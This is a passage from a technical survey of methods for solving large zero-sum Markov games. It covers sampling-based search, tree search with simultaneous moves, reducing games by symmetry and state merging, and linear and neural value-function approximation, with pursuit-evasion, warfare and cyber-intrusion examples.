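The number of samples m does not depend on S. The average of m bounded random numbers is close to its expectation with high probability, whether they come from ten possible states or ten billion. The error grows by a small amount with each level, and m only has to be large enough to make a bad average unlikely anywhere in the tree. For payoffs of at most 1 and n actions per player, Kearns and colleagues require

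m > c( (T³/ε²) log(T/ε) + T log(n/ε) )

for some constant c. The resulting strategies then form a 2Tε-equilibrium of the game with T rounds.

The number of matrix games grows exponentially with T. Each state in the tree has n²m successors, so the lowest level alone contains (n²m)ᵀ matrix games. Kearns and colleagues give the size of the tree as mᵀ, which leaves out the n² pairs of actions. For a 0.1-equilibrium with T = 3 and five actions per player, ε is 1/60, and the bound gives m ≈ 505,000 even with c = 1. The lowest level then has about 2 × 10²¹ matrix games.

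In practice one would use far fewer samples and give up the guarantee. With m = 10, the same search solves 15.7 million matrix games. Four ordinary sweeps reach the same depth, and they take less work if the game has fewer than about 3.9 million states. They also give strategies for every state, whereas the search must be run again in the next round.

Discount factors close to 1 make even this impractical. In the pursuit game with γ = 0.95, bringing the error from later rounds below 0.1 takes 45 rounds of lookahead. With one pursuer, one evader and no random moves, a full tree has about 25⁴⁵ branches, or roughly 10⁶³. The game has only 2,401 states, so the tree repeats the same states many times. A program that stored and reused each result would be doing value iteration on the reachable states.

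Kearns and colleagues also require both players to take their strategies from the same run. In general-sum games, small differences between samples can lead separate runs to different equilibria. This matters much less in zero-sum games, because a strategy that is optimal in a nearly correct table guarantees nearly the full value against any opponent.

### Tree search with simultaneous moves

Monte Carlo tree search examines some states more than others. It simulates many plays from the current state, stores the results in a growing tree, and uses them to decide which moves to simulate next. When the players move at the same time, each node of the tree is a matrix game with unknown entries, and each player needs a rule for choosing actions there. One such rule is regret matching. Another is decoupled UCT, in which each player scores their own actions without regard to what the opponent did.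 An action's score is its average result so far plus a bonus if the player has rarely tried it, and the player picks the action with the highest score.

In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013) proved that the search eventually reaches an approximate equilibrium if the rule for choosing actions is approximately Hannan consistent and explores enough. Hannan consistency means that in the long run, a player does as well as the best single action would have done. Tests of regret matching and another rule, Exp3, agreed with the theorem on random games and selected worst cases.

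*Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) shows that a search that applies Hannan consistent selection rules directly to the observed payoffs may not converge to an equilibrium. A node's payoffs come from plays further down the tree, where the players are still learning, so the payoffs keep changing in ways that depend on both players' choices. Additional averaging over the players' joint actions restores the guarantee of convergence, but it slowed convergence in the experiments.

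### Searching with the solutions of smaller games

In pursuit games with large teams, each node of the tree has too many joint moves to search them all. The primitive-guided tree search of Kumar and colleagues narrows the choice. Before play begins, it solves the games with one or two pursuers against one evader on the same graph by value iteration. During play, it uses these solutions in two ways:

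- **Choosing moves.** At each new node, the program considers the pursuers closest to each evader and draws moves from the equilibrium strategies of the small games. It adds some shortest-path moves and random moves, and searches only combinations of these candidates.
- **Estimating values.** Where the search stops, the program matches pairs of pursuers, and then single pursuers, to evaders and adds up the values of the corresponding small games.

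With only one evader, the value estimate equals the value for the best pair of pursuers. The estimate cannot exceed the true value, because the other pursuers could stay out of the way.

The tests used two 7-by-7 grids, a 200-point graph of the board game Scotland Yard and a 151-point graph of Atlanta. The reported numbers of states are 13 million for each grid, 3.4 billion for Atlanta and 14 billion for Scotland Yard. These correspond to four pursuers against one evader, if positions that differ only by swapping pursuers are counted as one. Solving the games with two pursuers took about a minute for each grid, 49 minutes for Atlanta and 6.5 hours for Scotland Yard. After that, each decision took about half a second, with at most 2,000 simulations and a depth of at most four rounds.

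Kumar and colleagues compared the method with four others. Interception sends pursuers along shortest paths to cut off the evader. Decomposition uses the strategies of the small games without a search. MT-PSRO trains neural networks and builds a collection of best replies, and NSGZero combines neural networks with tree search. The table shows each method's score against the most damaging fixed path to an exit. A score of 1 means the evader never escapes within the time limit.

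| Map | Interception | Decomposition | MT-PSRO | NSGZero | Guided search, regret matching | Guided search, decoupled UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid 1 (easy) | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Grid 2 (hard) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Scotland Yard | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Atlanta | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The guided search has the highest score on every map. NSGZero was trained against evaders that take a shortest path. It scored 0.98 against them on Scotland Yard and 1.0 in Atlanta, but 0.00 on both maps against the most damaging path. The games with two pursuers account for much of the guided search's advantage. Without them, the regret-matching version's score on Scotland Yard falls from 0.73 to 0.15. Removing them makes almost no difference on Grid 2.

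The method is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, because the search may leave out a move that matters, it stops after a few rounds, and its value estimates ignore cooperation between more than two pursuers. The scores in the table cannot replace such a guarantee, because they assume an evader that commits to a path in advance, and an evader that reacts to the pursuers can do better. When the evader on Grid 2 used guided search with decoupled UCT, the regret-matching pursuers scored 0.07, far below the 0.46 in the table. Decomposition scored 0.15 against the same evader, although Kumar and colleagues write that their pursuers consistently achieve the highest rewards.

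Measuring what the pursuers' strategy guarantees against every evader would require computing the strategy in every state the evader could bring about. At half a second per decision, doing this for all 13 million states of a grid would take about 77 days on the same machine.

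## Replacing the state space with a smaller one

Searching from the current state avoids most of the states in a large game, but the search must be repeated every round. Another remedy is to build a smaller game, solve it completely, and use its solution in the large one. Some smaller games have the same values as the original, while others only approximate them.

### Symmetric states

In the pursuit game with four pursuers, swapping the positions of two pursuers gives a different state, but the payoffs and moves are the same except for their labels. This swap is an example of a symmetry, which is a relabelling of the states, with a matching relabelling of each player's actions, that leaves all payoffs and transition probabilities unchanged.

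States that a symmetry maps to each other have equal values. Value iteration from zeros gives them equal estimates at the start. If symmetric states have equal estimates before a sweep, their tables contain the same entries, perhaps with the rows and columns in a different order, so their estimates are still equal after the sweep and in the limit. A program can therefore store one state from each group of symmetric states and use the stored state's value whenever play would lead to another member of the group.

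If the exits also lie symmetrically on the 7-by-7 grid, the program can treat rotated and reflected positions as the same too. The times in the table are based on 90 sweeps at one millisecond per state, as before.

| Positions treated as the same | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 282,475,249 | 294 days |
| Those that differ by swapping pursuers | 13,265,525 | 14 days |
| Also rotations and reflections | 1,661,836 | 1.7 days |

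Symmetry helps most when a game has many identical pieces, each with few possible states. Twenty lamps have about a million settings, but if only the number of lit lamps matters, there are 21 cases. For four pursuers on 49 squares, treating positions that differ only by swapping pursuers as the same state reduces the number of states by at most a factor of 4! = 24. Even with this reduction, adding a fifth pursuer would multiply the number of states by 10.6, compared with 49 without it.

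Some symmetries swap the two players. In a soccer game with identical ends, rotating the pitch and swapping the teams reverses the sign of every state's value. Value iteration then needs to compute values for only half of the states, and any state that this symmetry leaves unchanged has value 0.

### Equivalent states

States can have interchangeable roles even if the game as a whole has no symmetry. Suppose we divide the states into groups so that all states in a group have the same payoff table, and each pair of actions gives them the same probability of moving into each group, though the individual next states may differ. If the estimates within each group are equal before a sweep, they remain equal after it, so value iteration needs to update only one state per group.

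A program can find the largest possible groups for a given labelling of the actions by first grouping states with the same payoff table. It then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some group, including their own, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. Each split adds a group, so there are at most S − 1 splits.

In the chase on a 10-by-10 board, a lamp that affected neither the score nor the moves could be dropped from the state in this way. If the board also wrapped round at its edges, only the position of one player relative to the other would matter, and the 10,000 states would reduce to 100. The ordinary board doesn't allow this second reduction, because the players' distances from the edges also matter.

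The splitting procedure needs the full list of states, which may be too long to store, so it is better to find equivalences in a structured description of the game before generating the list.

### States and actions that a proof removes

Knowing how the players behave in equilibrium can shrink a game further. *Dynamic Operational Planning in Warfare* proves results about equilibrium behavior for military campaigns in which two sides fight over objectives arranged in ordered lines called axes. In each round, every commander can attack or reinforce one objective. A side can reach an objective only if it controls every objective between that one and its own base. One side incurs a loss in every round for each objective the other side holds.

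The main theorem is that holding more objectives never makes a side worse off. It relies on two assumptions:

- Holding more objectives never lowers a side's chances of success in an attack or a defence.
- A side that reinforces an objective it holds is at least as likely to keep it as it would be to capture it from an enemy who reinforces it.

The proof is by induction on sweeps. It compares two states that differ only in one objective, which our side holds in the first state and the enemy holds in the second. In the first state, our side gives the same orders as it would in the second, except that it reinforces the objective if it would have attacked it. By the second assumption, our side is then at least as likely to control the objective after the round as it would be from the second state. A matching argument covers the enemy's orders, so the first state is at least as good for our side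 as the second after every sweep, and therefore in the limit.

The theorem can fail without the second assumption. In the paper's counterexample, one objective changes hands whenever the side without it attacks, and the position stops changing after one round. The side that starts with this objective loses it permanently, so for γ above 0.5 it does better starting without it. The first assumption also leaves out the real danger of spreading forces too thin.

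By the theorem, in some equilibrium every commander issues an order in every round, always at the front line of an axis. With 22 objectives, considering only these actions reduces the largest number of actions from 320 to 32.

The number of states falls for a simpler reason. If each side starts with an unbroken stretch of every axis, the pattern becomes irregular only when both sides attack at the front and both succeed, so that the two objectives there swap owners. An axis with n objectives then has n + 1 regular patterns and n − 1 swapped ones, or 2n in total, instead of 2ⁿ. A program could also find these states by searching forward from the start, but it would need the theorem to discard the actions.

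The next table shows the reduced games. The last column is for the version of value iteration that checks each payoff table for saddle points and dominated actions.

| Objectives | States before | States after | Most actions before | Most actions after | Value iteration | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 2.8 s | 0.5 s |
| 10 | 1,024 | 256 | 16 | 8 | 30 s | 7 s |
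| 14 | 16,384 | 2,304 | 72 | 16 | 4.9 min | 1.4 min |
| 18 | 262,144 | 6,400 | 160 | 16 | 23 min | 6.6 min |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | 51,200 | 320 | 32 | 5.9 h | 2.4 h |

The three largest campaigns could be solved only in reduced form. For 10 objectives, the reduced game can be solved 35 times as fast as the original, or about 150 times as fast with the checks. In the study, the checks reduce the time needed to solve the reduced games by an average of 72 percent across the five campaigns, ranging from 82 percent in the smallest to 59 percent in the largest.

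The reduced game still grows exponentially, but with the number of axes rather than objectives. With five axes of five objectives each, it has 100,000 reachable states, compared with 33.6 million in the original game, and each further axis multiplies the number by ten.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

Few large games have enough exactly equivalent states to make the state space much smaller. One can also merge states that are only similar, or replace the matrix game at a state with a simpler summary, and accept some error.

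Let T̂ be the operator that uses the summaries, and v̂ the list of values it converges to. We assume that T̂ is also a contraction with factor γ, as it is when each summary is itself a matrix game with discounted continuation values. Suppose that with the true values v* as continuation values, no summary is off by more than ε. Then

‖v̂ − v*‖ = ‖T̂v̂ − Tv*‖ ≤ ‖T̂v̂ − T̂v*‖ + ‖T̂v* − Tv*‖ ≤ γ‖v̂ − v*‖ + ε,

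and rearranging gives

‖v̂ − v*‖ ≤ ε/(1−γ).

Zhu proves the bound this way. One cannot measure ε directly because it depends on the unknown values v*. But the residual of v̂ in the original game, divided by 1−γ, bounds the same error, and computing the residual takes only one full sweep.

For example, suppose that before each round of the game between Chooser and Hider, a fair coin toss decides the rules, and both players see the result. In state 1, Hider puts one coin in the left hand or two in the right, and in state 2, two in the left or one in the right. Each round is worth 2/3 in either state, so with γ = 0.9 both states have value 20/3. Chooser names the left hand with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 1/3 in state 2.

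Merging the two states and averaging their payoffs gives the table

| | Hider: left | Hider: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooser: left** | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Chooser: right** | 0 | 1.5 |

which is worth 0.75 per round, or 7.5 in total. The summary is off by 0.75 − 2/3 = 1/12 in each state. The bound is therefore (1/12)/0.1, or about 0.83, which is exactly the error.

Merging the states does more damage to the strategies. In the merged game both players mix evenly. If Chooser does this in the real game, Hider can always use the hand that holds a single coin and concede only 1/2 per round, so Chooser's guarantee falls from 6.67 to 5. The two states have the same value but require different mixtures, and a strategy for the merged game must use the same mixture in both.

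A player can avoid this loss by merging only the values. At each original state, the player builds that state's own table, with 7.5 as every continuation value, and solves it. This adds the same number to every entry, so Chooser recovers the optimal mixtures of 2/3 and 1/3. The player needs to solve the table only for the state that play has reached.

### Detailed games inside a coarse game

Hierarchical models use summaries systematically. *A Multi-Resolution Dynamic Game Framework for Cross-Echelon Decision-Making in Cyber Warfare* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) models an intrusion into a computer network at two levels. In the coarse game, each state is a segment of the network, such as a web server or an office site. The attacker picks a segment to enter next, and the defender picks a connection to secure. Each segment contains a detailed game tree of individual attack techniques and countermeasures.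 The tree's leaves record where the attacker ends up.

Two operations connect the levels:

1. To zoom in on a segment, give each leaf of its tree a payoff equal to the expected reward for trying to move to the corresponding segment plus the discounted value of what follows, then solve the tree.
2. To zoom out, take the probabilities with which play reaches the leaves and use them as the attacker's strategy for that segment in the coarse game.

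In a case study with five segments, zooming in on three or all five of them lowered the attacker's computed value. Yang and Zhu warn that zooming may not improve a strategy that is already good. Their procedure stops after a chosen list of zooms, whether or not the values have converged, so the result may not be an equilibrium of the detailed game.

Zhu's networks of linked games avoid this problem by including the detailed games in value iteration. Each sweep solves every local game using the current values at its exits. If a local game is a tree, it can be solved in time polynomial in its size, and the solving times of the local games add up instead of multiplying.

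In an example from the same work, an attacker has reached a server with valuable files, where the defender may have planted decoys. The attacker can copy files at once or first spend effort on identifying the genuine ones. The detailed game has a saddle point in which the defender plants decoys and the attacker identifies the genuine files first, and its value to the attacker is 11. The coarse summary lets the attacker choose genuine files freely, which raises the value to 15. With ε = 4 and γ = 0.85, the bound allows an error of 26.7. The actual error is 4 at the server and 2.65 one step earlier, where the coarse summary raises the attacker's value from 12.11 to 14.75. The bound is loose because it allows for the same error in every round, whereas play visits the server only once.

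The decomposed model of the 39-segment network is of this kind. Zhu cites it from a manuscript still in preparation. It has 10⁴ tree nodes, or about 260 per segment. It replaces a single tree of 10²⁵ nodes covering an eight-stage campaign, which corresponds to roughly 1,300 continuations per stage (1,300⁸ ≈ 10²⁵).

The decomposition assumes that only the attacker's location carries over from one segment to the next. Zhu lists several ways this assumption can fail: passwords stolen in one segment may work in another, hidden software may survive, the attacker may have learned the layout of the network, and the defender may have learned about the attacker. The model also assumes that only one local game is active at a time. If two intrusions compete for the same security staff, the state has to describe both.

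Anything else that matters later must become part of the state. In Zhu's example, an attacker who has stolen a password can identify the genuine files for free. The server then needs two versions of its local game, worth 11 without the password and 12 with it, and the attacker's value one step earlier rises from 12.11 to 12.42. Only the server's state has to be split in two, because no other local game depends on the password. If ten such yes-or-no facts mattered in every segment, the 39 states would become almost 40,000.

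### Linear value functions

Another way to shrink the problem is to replace the list of S values by a formula with a few adjustable numbers. A linear value function has the form

v̂(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

where the features φᵢ are quantities that a program can compute for any state. In a pursuit game they might be the evader's distance to the nearest exit and to each pursuer. The program stores only the k weights, however many states there are.

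Fitted value iteration adapts the weights as follows:

1. Draw a sample D of states.
2. At each state s in D, build the table with entries r(s,a,b) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a,b) v̂(s′), solve it, and call its value y(s).
3. Choose new weights that minimise the sum of (v̂(s) − y(s))² over D.
4. Repeat with the new weights.

Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, extend the standard error bounds for one-player problems to approximate value functions in zero-sum games. The error is at most the residual divided by 1−γ. They add that the residual is impractical to compute for a very large game. Sampling states gives only a lower bound on it, since the worst state may be outside the sample.

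Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, analyse how the errors build up over the iterations. Their bound on the final strategy's shortfall is

2γε/(1−γ)² + ε′/(1−γ)²,

where ε is the error of each fit and ε′ the error from choosing strategies imperfectly in the matrix games.

If both errors are measured by their maximum over all states, the first term follows from two earlier arguments. Fitting errors accumulate like solver errors, to at most ε/(1−γ), and a strategy that is optimal in tables built from values with error e falls short by at most 2γe/(1−γ). Substituting ε/(1−γ) for e gives the first term, 2γε/(1−γ)².

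In the pursuit game with γ = 0.95, a fitting error of 0.01 gives a bound of 7.6 on the shortfall, which is too large to be useful because all values lie between −1 and 1. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, every fit would need an error of at most about 0.00013.

Least squares limits the average error but may leave a large error in rare states. Pérolat and colleagues therefore work with averaged errors. Bounds of this type also contain a factor called the concentrability coefficient, which grows if some strategies visit certain states much more often than they appear in the sample. In *On the Use of Non-Stationary Strategies*, Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016) obtain better bounds with strategies that change over time.

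### How fitting can diverge

These bounds assume that each fit is accurate, which is not guaranteed. Suppose a game has two states, all payoffs are 0, and play always moves to state 2. The only feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so with weight w the estimates are w and 2w. The true values are both 0, which w = 0 represents exactly.

With γ = 0.9, the target in both states is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. The least-squares fit to both targets is w′ = (1 × 1.8w + 2 × 1.8w)/(1² + 2²) = 1.08w. The weight grows by 8 percent in every iteration, and after 100 iterations it is about 2,200 times its starting value. The weight grows without bound for every γ above 5/6.

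A sweep reduces the largest error, but a least-squares fit can increase it. In the example, the fit weights both states equally, although play spends all its time in state 2. If the sample contains only state 2, the fit gives w′ = 0.9w, so w converges.

Lagoudakis and Parr describe the general result behind this, which is that the fitted values converge if the strategies are fixed and the fit weights each state by how often play visits it in the long run. Their weighted error is at most 1/√(1−γ²) times that of the best possible fit, a factor of 2.3 at γ = 0.9 and 7.1 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee no longer holds once the players choose their actions, because the visit frequencies then depend on strategies that change from one iteration to the next.

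Value iteration combined with a suitably weighted fit is still a contraction in a class that Lagoudakis and Parr call opt-out games. In these games, the players can try to end the process but cannot otherwise influence it, like two business partners with buy-out clauses. The matrix game at each state therefore depends on only one continuation value, that of carrying on from there, so solving it cannot enlarge an error at any state.

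Value iteration with a fitting step converges in every game if the fit estimates each state's value as a weighted average of the values at sampled states, with fixed nonnegative weights. Such a fit cannot increase the largest error, so the whole update remains a contraction with factor γ. Merging states is the simplest case. The fit in the example is not an average, because it doubles the estimate for state 1 to get the estimate for state 2.

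Policy iteration with features has its own difficulties. In *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games*, Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016) show that least-squares policy iteration is a form of Newton's method and investigate quasi-Newton methods, which approximate the derivatives. Winnicki and Srikant point out that extensions of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method to fitted values have the same convergence problems as the original.

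### A matrix game at every sampled state

Features shorten the list of values, but they do not simplify the players' choice in a state. The formula for v̂ supplies the numbers in the table, but the target y(s) is still the value of that table, and computing it still requires finding the best mixed strategy. A player must also find this strategy during play, because v̂ gives only the value of a state.

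An approximate version of minimax-Q, which fits a function q(s,a,b) instead of v̂, must also solve these tables. Lagoudakis and Parr suggest that the number of linear programs may have discouraged research on large games. They use least-squares policy iteration because it learns from fewer samples, and report that it found very good strategies for Littman's soccer game after a relatively small number of random practice games.

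The computation is faster because the program solves matrix games only at the sampled states. With 10,000 sampled states and 90 iterations, it solves 900,000 matrix games, which takes 15 minutes at one millisecond each. The full computation for four pursuers solves 25.4 billion. Features don't reduce the number of actions, so each table still has up to 625 rows.

### Neural networks

A neural network can also represent the value function. It has many more parameters and learns its own features during training. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) tested fitted value iteration with neural networks on turn-based board games in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*. Each target is a maximum over the legal moves, so there are no matrix games to solve. The program plays against itself and trains the network on the positions it reaches. In the main tests, it chooses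 a random move 30 percent of the time.

This procedure combines approximation, targets built from the network's own estimates, and data from moves other than the current best ones. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad" because it can make training diverge. Yet none of the 20 training runs diverged in either Connect Four, which has about 10¹² positions, or Hex on a 7-by-7 board, which has about 10²².

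Boige and colleagues compared the learned values with exact ones from perfect solvers. The learned values were more accurate than those of their version of AlphaZero, which trains its network with tree search. In matches against AlphaZero, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, fitted value iteration averaged −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex. It evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero used 512 simulations.

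In the larger games Othello and 9-by-9 Go, fitted value iteration with one-move lookahead lost to MiniZero, an AlphaZero-style program that runs 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when its search used the values from fitted value iteration instead of its own.

Boige and colleagues hypothesize that errors may partly cancel when players alternate, because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other a move earlier. Some cancellation is also possible in a game with simultaneous moves, since both players respond to the errors in the same table, but these experiments do not test it. Training for such a game would also take more computation. The program collects 16,384 positions between updates of the network that supplies the targets, and each would require solving a matrix game instead of finding a maximum.

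Recent results are less encouraging for games with simultaneous moves. In the pursuit tests by Kumar and colleagues, the neural method NSGZero failed on the two largest maps when the evader took the most damaging path. It had trained only against evaders that took the shortest path, so its sample probably contained few of the states on other routes. The concentrability coefficient measures this kind of mismatch between the states sampled in training and those reached in play.
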